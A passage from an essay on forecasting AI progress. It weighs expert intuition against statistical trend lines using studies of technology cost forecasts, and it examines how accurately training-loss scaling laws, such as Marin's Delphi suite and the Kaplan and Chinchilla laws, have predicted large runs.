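The best-known research on experts versus formulas began in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies. Each compared the predictions of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of a simple statistical formula, for outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mainly from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

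The clinicians do worse partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, using the personality-test profiles of 861 patients with independent diagnoses. For each clinician he fitted a formula for how that person weighed the test's 11 scales. He then gave the clinicians and their formulas new cases, and nearly every formula was more accurate than the clinician it was based on. Since each formula contained only the clinician's own habits, its only advantage was that it gave the same answer to the same case every time.

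Kahneman and Klein point out that in these noisy settings formulas were often wrong too, though less often than experts, and that people usually find a simple, reliable cue if there is one. They therefore don't conclude that experts are incompetent. By their account, formulas clearly outperform people when cues are so weak that people struggle to detect them or use them consistently, and when outcomes are so predictable that errors come only from lapses of attention. Between those extremes, an experienced person may do as well as a formula or better.

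Klein's side of the argument also has force because formulas need favourable conditions. They require the right list of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, and circumstances stable enough that the formula doesn't go out of date. Someone has to watch for changes, and genuine experts are good at noticing unusual cases. Some physicians realise that a patient fits no familiar category and deliberately search for the true diagnosis, whereas a formula would assign the patient to one of its existing categories. Kahneman and Klein think experts are better at noticing anomalies than at judging their own hunches. Experts have practised seeing the patterns that anomalies break, but a sound intuition feels the same as a faulty one.

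Experts can also supply the variables for a formula. Researchers studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. By asking them about particular incidents, the researchers compiled a list of the cues they used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a statistician who started from the adult signs would have got those backwards. One of the researchers and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme.

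### What an AI engineer has had the chance to learn

An engineer who distrusts a data mix on sight works in something close to a kind environment. She can train a small model on the mix, see the loss within days and compare it with another mix's. Some cues are stable enough that Hugging Face has written them down, as in its warning about arXiv papers. After hundreds of comparisons, her feel for small runs should be good for the same reason a fire commander's feel for buildings is. Experiments on AI researchers can test this.

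Her feel for very large runs is probably weaker. A company does few of them, each can last weeks or months, and so much changes between them that it is hard to tell what caused a difference in results. Small runs can also mislead her about large ones. Beren, for example, describes a bug that does no harm until the model is big enough to exploit it.

Forecasting that AI systems will complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028 is a different task for the same engineer. To learn to make such forecasts, she would have to make many of them and see how they turned out. Karpathy has watched predictions in the field for some 15 years. Of the ten-year forecasts made in that time, only those from the first five years or so have reached their target dates, and the periods they cover overlap so much that they amount to little more than one test. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores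 can be checked more often, but even a long career allows perhaps ten or twenty of them, and training methods change during that time.

Kahneman's account suggests that she will feel confident about 2028 anyway, because her daily work keeps reinforcing her sense that she understands AI. Her listeners may make the same mistake. Her forecast may still be right, but her experience adds little to its credibility. People in unpredictable environments are sometimes right by chance, and Kahneman and Klein warn that they are prone to an illusion of skill.

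As in the typhoid ward, an AI forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. When the head of a laboratory forecasts rapid progress, investors may pay for more compute, which then produces some of that progress. When the forecast comes true, the forecaster may conclude that AI naturally advances at that speed, although the speed depended partly on the money. The mistake would become clear if the funding stopped, as it did in Carlini's NASA example.

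Klein's reasoning implies that the engineer contributes most to a long-range forecast by supplying unusual facts. She may know that a benchmark score jumped because the test questions had leaked into the training data, or that two apparently separate models are versions of the same one. Either fact is a good reason to correct a statistician's trend line. But spotting a bad data point in 2026 neither requires nor provides any intuition about what will happen in 2030.

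### Trend lines tested on other technologies

Trend extrapolation can fail too. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how often and how badly, using the cost records of 53 technologies. They open with three examples, only one of which became cheaper over the long term. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-term trend. Electricity from nuclear power has become two or three times more expensive. Solar modules cost $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013.

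The economists tested their method by hindcasting, which means making forecasts for past years using only earlier data and comparing them with what happened. Each forecast extended the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost up to that point. Many of the records had only 15 or 20 points, too few to test the method on any one technology, so the economists assumed that all the technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own rate of change and noisiness, and pooled the errors. After adjusting for noisiness, the errors from different technologies and time spans fitted a single distribution.

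That distribution lets a forecaster estimate how likely a trend is to continue. Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond gave a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They found clear examples of trends that broke, and they included the errors from those trends in their results. They concluded that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

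In its simplest form, their theory gives a formula for the size of the error:

expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's random deviation on the logarithmic scale, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term, τ, arises because future shocks add up, and the second, τ²/m, because a short record gives only a rough estimate of the trend. For a forecast ten years ahead from five years of changes, the bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30, so the typical error is about 5.5 times K. With twenty years of changes it falls to about 3.9 times K, and even with an infinitely long record it would be about 3.2 times K. When the forecast covers as many years as the record, the two terms are equal, and half of the squared error comes from not knowing the trend. Actual errors were larger than this simple version implies, so the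 economists extended the model to let one year's deviation carry over into the next.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested a formula that is closer to an AI scaling law. An experience curve assumes that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Wright described this pattern for aeroplanes in 1936. They tested the method on past data for 51 products and technologies, normally fitting the curve to only five yearly changes at a time. It worked reasonably well, but on the whole it did about as well as assuming that costs decline steadily over time.

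The two methods tend to agree because production of most products grows at a fairly steady exponential rate. On logarithmic scales, if ω is the effect of production on cost and r is the yearly growth of production, cost changes by ω × r each year. Extrapolating cost from time then gives nearly the same line as extrapolating it from production, unless r changes. The hindcasts don't show how well anyone would have predicted such a change, because Lafond and colleagues put the true figures for later production into the formula. Scaling laws have the same limitation, since they don't predict how much compute companies will buy.

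They also found that ω is easier to estimate when production has fluctuated, because smooth growth offers few contrasts to learn from. AI developers are better off here than makers of solar panels, because they can choose to train models at widely different sizes, as Marin did with Delphi, and see the effect of compute directly, though nobody can vary calendar years in the same way.

### Formulas against the experts

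*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of forecast against 2019 costs for six energy technologies that had elicited forecasts and recorded costs. In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs and the probabilities they attach to it. The model-based forecasts used time trends and experience curves, starting from various past years.

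The formulas did better overall than the experts. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer. But every method underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, points out in a CMCC press release, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the study covers one period and a group of correlated technologies. Because the six technologies got cheaper together, they provide less evidence than six independent tests would.

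Other comparisons also show experts underestimating progress. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a paper on electric trucks, cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half of what a similar survey had predicted in 2015. In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, still described many published projections as too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

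Forecasts for nuclear power erred in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They say expert opinion can be biased by common information, herding and vested interest. AI laboratories are open to all three, and their vested interest makes nuclear power an uncomfortable comparison. But Carlini's account of treating language models as toys around 2020 looks more like the battery forecasts. The energy record therefore doesn't show in which direction AI developers are likely to be wrong.

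Studies more consistently find that experts are overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in past reviews, actual values fell outside experts' ranges too often. Meng and colleagues also found that experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than those of the formulas. So there is some reason to widen a developer's range of dates at both ends.

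### Asking experts what they can judge

Farmer and Lafond recommend using formulas and experts side by side. Energy researchers have found a way to combine the two when a technology is too new to have a record. A recent example is geothermal power. The International Energy Agency asked experts about future costs and projected that they could fall by up to 80% by 2035. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) lists all 514 geothermal plants that came online over seven decades, with cost data for 206 of them. Costs had risen by about 20% with each doubling of capacity. The 90% interval is wide, from a rise of about 3% to one of about 41%, but it leaves little room for a historical trend toward cheaper plants.

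Two newer designs might do better. One creates artificial cracks in the rock, and the other circulates fluid through sealed wells. Too few plants of either kind exist to fit a curve, so Mueller and colleagues asked eleven experts to rate how complex the projects are and how much each plant has to be adapted to its site, on a scale from 1 to 6 with other technologies as reference points. High complexity and extensive site adaptation have been associated with slow cost declines in other technologies. The experts rated the new designs as more complex than conventional plants and only slightly easier to standardise, and the researchers concluded that rapid cost declines worldwide are unlikely.

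Sievert and colleagues had tested this method in 2024 on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels. They used experts' ratings to choose a range of experience rates for each technology, then compared the resulting cost ranges with historical costs. The overlap was between 83% and 100%. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three technologies, and the experts who rated solar panels may have been influenced by knowing how cheap they became. Still, the division of labour makes sense, because experts rate something they handle every day, and data from many other technologies turn their ratings into a forecast.

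Geothermal drilling also depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and one interviewee said that a crew takes two years to become fully effective. That skill is valuable on site, but Mueller and colleagues count it among the reasons why costs have not fallen worldwide, because knowledge that stays with a crew doesn't reach the next project. So a field can have highly skilled practitioners even when its costs aren't falling.

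An AI version of the method would ask developers about tasks instead of asking them to predict dates. Developers know from their work how easily a program can check an answer, how long one round of training and testing takes, and how much special data a new subject needs. Amodei already reasons this way when he sets aside a few points of probability for tasks whose results are hard to verify. The method also needs a record of how quickly many abilities improved and what characteristics each had, and that record is missing. Energy researchers had decades of cost data, but AI researchers would have to assemble the equivalent from a few years of scores.

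### How far the results carry over to AI

The AI series are short. The time horizons that Clark lists cover about three years, from GPT-4 in 2023 to early 2026. If the formula for yearly costs applied to them, uncertainty about the trend would account for half of the squared error in a forecast three years ahead and two thirds in a forecast six years ahead. More models within the same three years would hardly help, because the estimated trend in a random walk depends only on the first and last points and the time between them. The choice between a doubling time of five months and one of seven reflects this uncertainty, and the gap between the resulting dates widens as the tasks get longer.

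AI's measures are also less stable. A dollar per watt means much the same in 1980 as in 2013, but benchmarks saturate, as CORE-Bench nearly has, and researchers then need a harder test and a new series. Loss avoids this problem but doesn't translate directly into abilities. Time horizons have no built-in ceiling, but measuring them requires longer and longer tasks. Kahneman and Klein require a reliable measure and a body of similar cases for a formula, and AI therefore only partly meets their requirements. Farmer and Lafond could pool 53 technologies, while AI has one history, and its benchmarks tend to rise together because the same models are tested on all of them.

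AI's trend over time depends on how fast investment grows, much as the fall in a product's cost depends on how fast production grows, and the right rate to assume is seldom obvious. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of rocket launches, projects that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if payload keeps growing at 13.3% a year, its average rate since 2010. The researchers chose 2010 because a statistical test suggested that costs had begun to fall faster then, but they call their projections arbitrary and also try longer and shorter windows.

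Even when the growth rate is settled, forecasters still have to choose the form of the curve. *The structure of technological learning*, which studies machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that defensible versions of the experience curve give materially different projections with the same learning rate. Extrapolation therefore also involves judgement, but the judgement is written down, so a critic can change one assumption and see how far the forecast date moves. In AI, the assumption that moves the date most may be the growth of compute, and developers get little feedback on that from years of training models.

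## Predicting a training run's loss before it starts

Developers who forecast a training run's loss don't have to guess how fast compute will grow, because they choose the run's size before making the forecast. A team with enough chips can also test its forecast within months, whereas Farmer and Lafond needed decades of cost records to test their trend lines. A few teams have done this publicly, and their results are the best evidence that extrapolation works in AI.

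### From three small runs to a forecast

A team can find the floor ε, the exponent b and the scale a in the simple formula for loss from three small runs of one recipe. Suppose models trained with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP finish with losses of 3.396, 2.930 and 2.600. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.466 and the second by 0.330, which is 0.708 times as much. If the formula holds, every tenfold increase multiplies the gap between the loss and the floor by 0.708. Because 10^(−0.15) is 0.708, the exponent is 0.15.

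We can calculate the floor from the same losses. From 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by 0.330, to 0.708 times its size. The gap must therefore be 1.13 at 10^20 and 0.80 at 10^21. The loss at 10^21 is 2.60, so the floor is 2.60 minus 0.80, or 1.80.

The team can now extrapolate by multiplication. The gap, or excess loss, should be 0.57 at 10^22 FLOP and 0.40 at 10^23. Adding the floor gives a forecast loss of 2.20 at 10^23. The team records this forecast, trains the large model and compares the actual loss with it.

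Real teams use many more than three small runs, because losses vary a little by chance. Suppose the model at 10^21 FLOP had finished at 2.610 instead of 2.600. The same arithmetic would give an exponent of 0.163, a floor of 1.91 and a forecast of 2.24, so an error of 0.01 in one small run would shift the forecast by almost 0.04. With dozens of runs, such errors partly cancel. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, use a fitting rule that gives large misses less weight than squared error does, so one unusual run has less effect on the fitted curve.

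### What a small error in the exponent does

Now suppose the team has the right floor and the right gap at 10^21 FLOP, but the true exponent is 0.13.

| Compute (FLOP) | Excess loss if the exponent is 0.15 | Excess loss if the exponent is 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10^22 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 10^23 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 10^24 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 10^25 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

At 10^23 FLOP the model finishes at a loss of 2.24 instead of the forecast 2.20. The difference is under 2%, but the team would need about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what it planned, to reach 2.20. The error also grows the further the team extrapolates. After k tenfold steps, the true gap is 10^(0.02·k) times the predicted one, which makes it about 5% larger than predicted after one step, 10% after two and 20% after four.

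Errors quoted as a percentage of total loss look small partly because the floor makes up most of the total. In the example, a forecast within 0.2% of 2.20 must predict the gap above the floor to within about 1%. If everything else is correct, this requires knowing the exponent to within about 0.002.

The best protection against a bad extrapolation is to fit a wide range of small runs, with the largest as close as possible in size to the planned run. The charts in *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which cover a later stage of training, let readers delete the largest of the small runs. Predictions for bigger models get worse as those runs are removed, and eventually the fit collapses.

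A forecaster should also distrust the error bars that come with the fit. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, and their 95% interval for the exponent on model size runs from 0.22 to 0.37. For a model a hundred times larger, the part of the loss that depends on size would shrink to 36% of its original value with the lowest exponent in that interval and to 18% with the highest. The combined forecast is less uncertain than this suggests, because errors in the fitted values partly offset one another, as they did in the example where the floor and the exponent both came out too high. But according to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard intervals rest on assumptions that extrapolation systematically breaks, such as that the formula has exactly the right form, and they are too narrow beyond the compute of the existing runs.

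### Dividing the compute between model and text

Developers usually fit a formula with model size and data as separate variables. The standard version comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla work:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor on the loss. The two shrinking terms are added together, so increasing only the model size or only the amount of training text soon gains little. As a rule of thumb, a run uses about 6 × N × D FLOP, so 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 25 billion parameters on about 670 billion tokens, or one with 50 billion parameters on half as many.

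To find the best split between model size and amount of training text, developers train several models with the same compute but different splits, and keep the one with the lowest loss. They repeat this at several levels of compute and extrapolate from the best splits to forecast the large run.

Some teams save compute by training every small model at one fixed ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that this makes some forecasts unreliable. At a fixed ratio, N and D rise together, and the exponents α and β are often nearly equal, so the two terms shrink at almost the same rate. If both exponents were 0.3 and the ratio were 20, the team could estimate only the sum A + 0.41·B from its runs, and a large A with a small B would fit as well as the reverse. The team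 could still forecast the loss of a bigger model at 20 tokens per parameter, but its forecast for a model at 500 would be close to a guess.

### Delphi

The strongest public test of this procedure is Marin's 2026 Delphi suite. Marin trained models with compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, fitted its formula to the smaller ones, and registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss before it knew the result. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, that model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens. The forecast drew on runs 300 times smaller and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

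A factor of 300 is about two and a half tenfold steps. On the toy curve, a miss of 0.2% is equivalent to misjudging the run's compute by about 8%, which is impressive. Luck may have contributed, since one run isn't enough to tell a precise method from a lucky one. Marin also trained models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP that it kept out of the fit, and repeated them with different random starting points, so readers can check the intermediate forecasts and see how much the loss varies by chance.

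The suite also follows the advice of Kricheli and colleagues on the ratio of tokens to parameters. One of its models has 6.7 billion parameters but trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter, whereas the largest trained on about 25 per parameter. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was a poor use of compute, but runs like it make it possible to separate the effects of model size and data.

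Marin could not have made this forecast a couple of years earlier. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the team guessed the hyperparameters for an earlier model with 32 billion parameters. The run then had loss spikes, and the team had to change the architecture partway through. A curve fitted to small models would have been little help in predicting the loss of a run like that.

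For Delphi, described in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*, Held and the Marin community replaced the guesses with rules. They used an optimizer that keeps each weight matrix at its starting magnitude, so they didn't need to choose a weight decay, the setting that normally stops weights from growing. They also lowered the learning rate for longer runs, multiplying it by (2.5 billion/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. This factor is about 0.74 for the model trained on 7 billion tokens and about 0.19 for the largest model, so reusing the small model's learning rate for the largest would have made it nearly four times too high from this factor alone.

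### Marin's larger runs

The Delphi curve applies only to the Delphi recipe. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* describes this as the usual condition for a scaling law, under which the models should share an architecture and training distribution and differ only in parameter count and amount of training. Marin soon switched to a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. Hall puts the theoretical speedup over Delphi at 6.7 times and the speedup on the team's chips at 3.6 times.

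If the larger figure means that the same loss takes 6.7 times less compute, the change would shrink the toy example's gap at 10^23 FLOP from 0.40 to 0.30. A forecaster still using the old curve would be off by about 4.5%, more than 20 times Delphi's error. The team needed new small runs and a new forecast.

The predicted loss for the model with 129 billion parameters was 2.252. Hall reports that the run finished within 1% of this prediction, and according to the summary published with Liang's announcement, its loss was lower than forecast. Together these put the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a second mixture of experts, Snowball, also finished within 1% of its target. Snowball has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. On the toy curve, a 1% error in loss is equivalent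 to an error of about 40% in compute. Still, both runs used about 10^23 FLOP and had no loss spikes.

In August 2026 the team began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, counting only active parameters, this takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, some 25 times as much as the earlier runs. According to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), an announcement by Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, the team used runs 300 times smaller to publicly predict the model's score on Paloma, a standard test of how well language models predict text.

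In early September, about two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was "lining up with our predictions". That was encouraging but weak evidence, because most of the training was still to come. The run finished on 5 November.

Even the final score will be a less clean test than Delphi's. The team intended to keep improving the model as it trained, so Open Athena presented the forecast as a lower bound on performance. If the model beats that bound, nobody can tell whether the improvements helped a little or the curve was too pessimistic. Dial lists several changes during the run, including two changes to the data mix and extensions of the model's context (the length of text it handles at once) from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Changing the mix can move the training loss without changing how good the model is. Dial notes that Snowball's loss isn't comparable with the 129-billion-parameter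 model's because Snowball was trained on more computer code, which is easier to predict. Scoring the model on a fixed test such as Paloma removes part of that problem.

Dial, who led the design of the model, worried less about the curve than about faults nobody had thought of. In the month before launch he ran as much work as possible on the new chips and read the plots by eye. One fault caused a part of the network to collapse about once in 10,000 training steps, in about one run in ten. A short test run would probably miss it. The full run took about 390,000 steps of 46.1 million tokens each, so the collapse would have happened dozens of times in a run with this fault. Another experiment trained the embedding, the layer that turns tokens into numbers, with the special optimizer. It looked fine at the planned learning rate, but at a rate 1.2 times higher the training signal spiked to about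 60 times its usual size. The team fixed both problems before launch.

Dial also preferred designs close to those of the earlier runs. The evidence that the recipe was stable would not have applied to a very different design, so a large change had to promise a bigger gain to be worth trying. This caution is part of the reason Marin's forecasts are good. It suits a project that is still approaching the frontier, where a slightly weaker model is still useful. Dial points out that a model meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it matches the best available. A company building such a model has more reason to risk an unfamiliar recipe, and its loss forecasts may be less accurate than Marin's.

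### Earlier forecasts by OpenAI and Gadre

Marin's method has well-known precedents. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes predicting the model's loss on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

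OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 10,000, much further than Delphi's 300. At that distance, an error of 0.02 in the exponent would put the gap off by 20%, so OpenAI must have had either a very consistent recipe or some luck. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI published the prediction and the result together and withheld the model's size, the amount of compute and the training data. A company can also choose which forecasts to write about, so readers of the report can't tell whether OpenAI made others that missed.

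In 2024 Gadre and co-authors published a far more detailed test. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets, and predicted the loss of two runs from experiments that took 300 times less compute. One run trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens, close to the best split of compute between model size and data. The other trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter. Developers often train small models on this much text because small models are cheaper to run after training. Qin and colleagues cite the work as showing that Chinchilla's formula extrapolates reliably to such heavily trained models.

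That result matters for Marin, whose 535-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 800 tokens per active parameter. But by the rule of thumb, both predicted runs used less than 10^22 FLOP, under a tenth of what Delphi's largest model used. Their results also appeared in the same paper as the forecasts, so readers have to trust that the team settled on its formula before seeing the results. Marin removed that doubt by publishing its forecast first.

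### What a loss forecast covers

A loss forecast also depends on having enough good text. Chinchilla's formula counts only fresh tokens, which the model sees once, and a company that runs out has to repeat its text or have a model paraphrase it. Qin and colleagues measured how much those extra tokens help by replacing D in the formula with D + η·D′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the value of each relative to a fresh token, from 0 (useless) to 1 (just as good).

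If a team trains on 30 trillion tokens by going through 10 trillion fresh tokens three times, and η is 0.5, the model learns as much as it would from 20 trillion fresh tokens. With the researchers' fitted exponent of 0.435, the part of the loss that depends on data would be about 19% higher than a forecast for 30 trillion fresh tokens. They found that η falls as repetition increases, and that larger models benefit less from repeated text. Their own models had at most 600 million parameters, so applying these results to a frontier model is an extrapolation. Repetition is still a concern for Marin. Hall writes that the team gathered about 20 trillion tokens of source data, and the 535-billion-parameter run used 18 trillion. A run ten times longer would need much more text, or a different curve to forecast its loss.

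Even an accurate loss forecast isn't enough to predict whether a model will finish the engineer's month-long software project. Marin forecast three benchmark scores for Delphi, but it needed a second fit to predict the scores from loss.

A loss forecast doesn't supply a date either. Open Athena expected the pretraining of the 535-billion-parameter model to end on 1 December, and it ended almost four weeks earlier. Dial's schedule had 15 days of buffer, which may explain part of the difference. The supplier had also delivered the chips several weeks early, which Hall had not expected. A team that can forecast its loss to within 1% was still nearly a month off on the end of a three-month run, so its accuracy on loss is no reason to trust its prediction about 2028.

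### Who can check

Outsiders can refit the Delphi curve from Marin's published numbers and also test the forecast itself. Measuring a finished model's loss on a fixed text takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so anyone who doubts the 0.2% figure can download the 25-billion-parameter model and measure its loss. The public could also watch the loss of the 535-billion-parameter run during training.

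An outsider can check Marin's forecast, but very few could make a rival forecast at the same scale and test it. A good chip sustains roughly 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so it would need about a week to train one of Delphi's models at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. A university group with a few dozen such chips could therefore redo much of the small end of the suite. A single chip would need more than six years to train the largest Delphi model and about 160 years to repeat the 535-billion-parameter run. For that run, Marin had ten full-time staff and used 768 of Nvidia's GB200 units, a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Open Athena says that compute on this scale is beyond most academic laboratories and even most commercial ones.

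Checking a formula is harder when developers publish less, but it can still turn up errors. DeepMind published the Chinchilla formula in 2022 without the losses of the individual runs. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a chart in the paper and refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind's published version didn't fit those points well and disagreed with two other estimates in the same paper. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The refitted formula agreed with the other two estimates, so DeepMind's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text still held. But for two years, anyone who put DeepMind's published numbers into the formula would have got the wrong answer with far too much confidence, even though the numbers came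 from some of the most skilled people in the field.

Besiroglu and colleagues needed only a chart with enough points on it to find this, not experience training frontier models. OpenAI's published chart for GPT-4 shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own. An outsider could trace its points and confirm that the curve passes through them, but couldn't train even the smallest of the models without the recipe.

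## The practical skill behind a smooth scaling curve

A team's training recipe can change the scaling law it gets from its small runs. OpenAI and DeepMind, for example, reached different answers about how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text.

### Two answers about how to spend compute

In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, with guidance from Dario Amodei, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They studied how to divide compute between a larger model and more text, and found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, which leaves a power of 0.27 for the amount of text. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put both exponents at about 0.5, so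 model and text should each grow about 3.2 times.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the OpenAI rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. The paper quotes the rule in full, and applying it to the 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla gives a model of about 820 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 67 billion parameters, which by the rule of thumb for compute means about 1.5 trillion tokens.

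Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla formula predicts a final loss of about 2.04 for the OpenAI design and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The difference is only 3%, but a run with a good split between parameters and text could reach 2.04 with about 15% of the compute. The 15% is a rough estimate, because nobody fitted the formula to models with so little text per parameter. Still, it suggests that a bad split can waste most of the compute in a very expensive run.

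### How the two laws came apart

Both teams trained similar networks for the same task, so the difference had to lie in how they trained or measured. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) examined how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out the embedding because models of different depths then fell on a single clean trend. The embedding is a tiny share of a large model's parameters, but roughly half of the total in a model with about 20 million.

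Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate 20 models in OpenAI's size range, then counted the parameters as OpenAI had. The fitted exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, even though the simulated models followed DeepMind's law. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

Porian and colleagues used the more expensive method. In more than 900 training runs, they reproduced OpenAI's procedure as closely as they could and then corrected it step by step. Their reproduction started with an exponent near 0.88, which was OpenAI's figure before it adjusted for the size of its training batches and got 0.73. The results below are for a dataset of web text.

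| Procedure | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's procedure, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also scale the warmup to the size of the model | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate over the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Hold the learning rate constant, but tune it, the batch size and one optimizer setting for each model size | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's output into a prediction for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the count understated the compute by roughly 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest.

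Warmup is the start of training, when developers gradually raise the learning rate from near zero. OpenAI used a 3,000-step warmup for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The best stopping point for the smaller models would have come before the warmup ended, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to finish it. This made small models seem to need more text than they did, so the amount of text needed seemed to grow too slowly with model size.

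Every model also used the same batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Each batch held more than 500,000 tokens, so the smallest efficient runs ended after a few hundred adjustments. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the way OpenAI lowered the learning rate during training, but correcting that moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

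Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, while Porian and colleagues find that warmup and tuning account for more than half of it. Porian and colleagues' explanation seems stronger because they reproduce both OpenAI's original exponent and the adjusted one, using roughly a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song. Both papers came out in June 2024, more than four years after the original law.

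Some of the field's most experienced researchers produced this law, and nothing in the fit would have led them to suspect the mistake. In the reproduction, the points for the 0.84 exponent lay almost on a straight line, with an R² (the share of the variation that a fit explains) of 0.999. The curve of loss against compute also looked fine, because two errors nearly cancelled. The long warmup and large batches made the small models' losses too high, while leaving the final layer out of the compute count made the runs appear to use less compute than they did.

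Training experience may even have misled Kaplan and colleagues. They reported that the learning-rate schedule had little effect on their results once a model had trained to convergence (until it had almost stopped improving). But they also concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to stop well before that point, where the schedule turned out to matter.

Fitting the formula also takes care. Kricheli and colleagues fitted OpenAI's formula 900 times, and in 183 of the fits the software adjusted only the exponents, leaving the other two of the four constants almost at their starting values. Researchers also haven't settled on which formula to use. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines features of OpenAI's formula and DeepMind's Chinchilla formula. In one test, its error on the most distant runs was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but in another the two errors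 were nearly equal.

### Searching instead of knowing

After this episode, many researchers concluded that scaling laws from very small models are unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) suspected that those models had not been tuned well enough. To test this, they chose hyperparameters by random search instead of intuition. For each run, a computer drew random values for seven hyperparameters, including the batch size and a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1.

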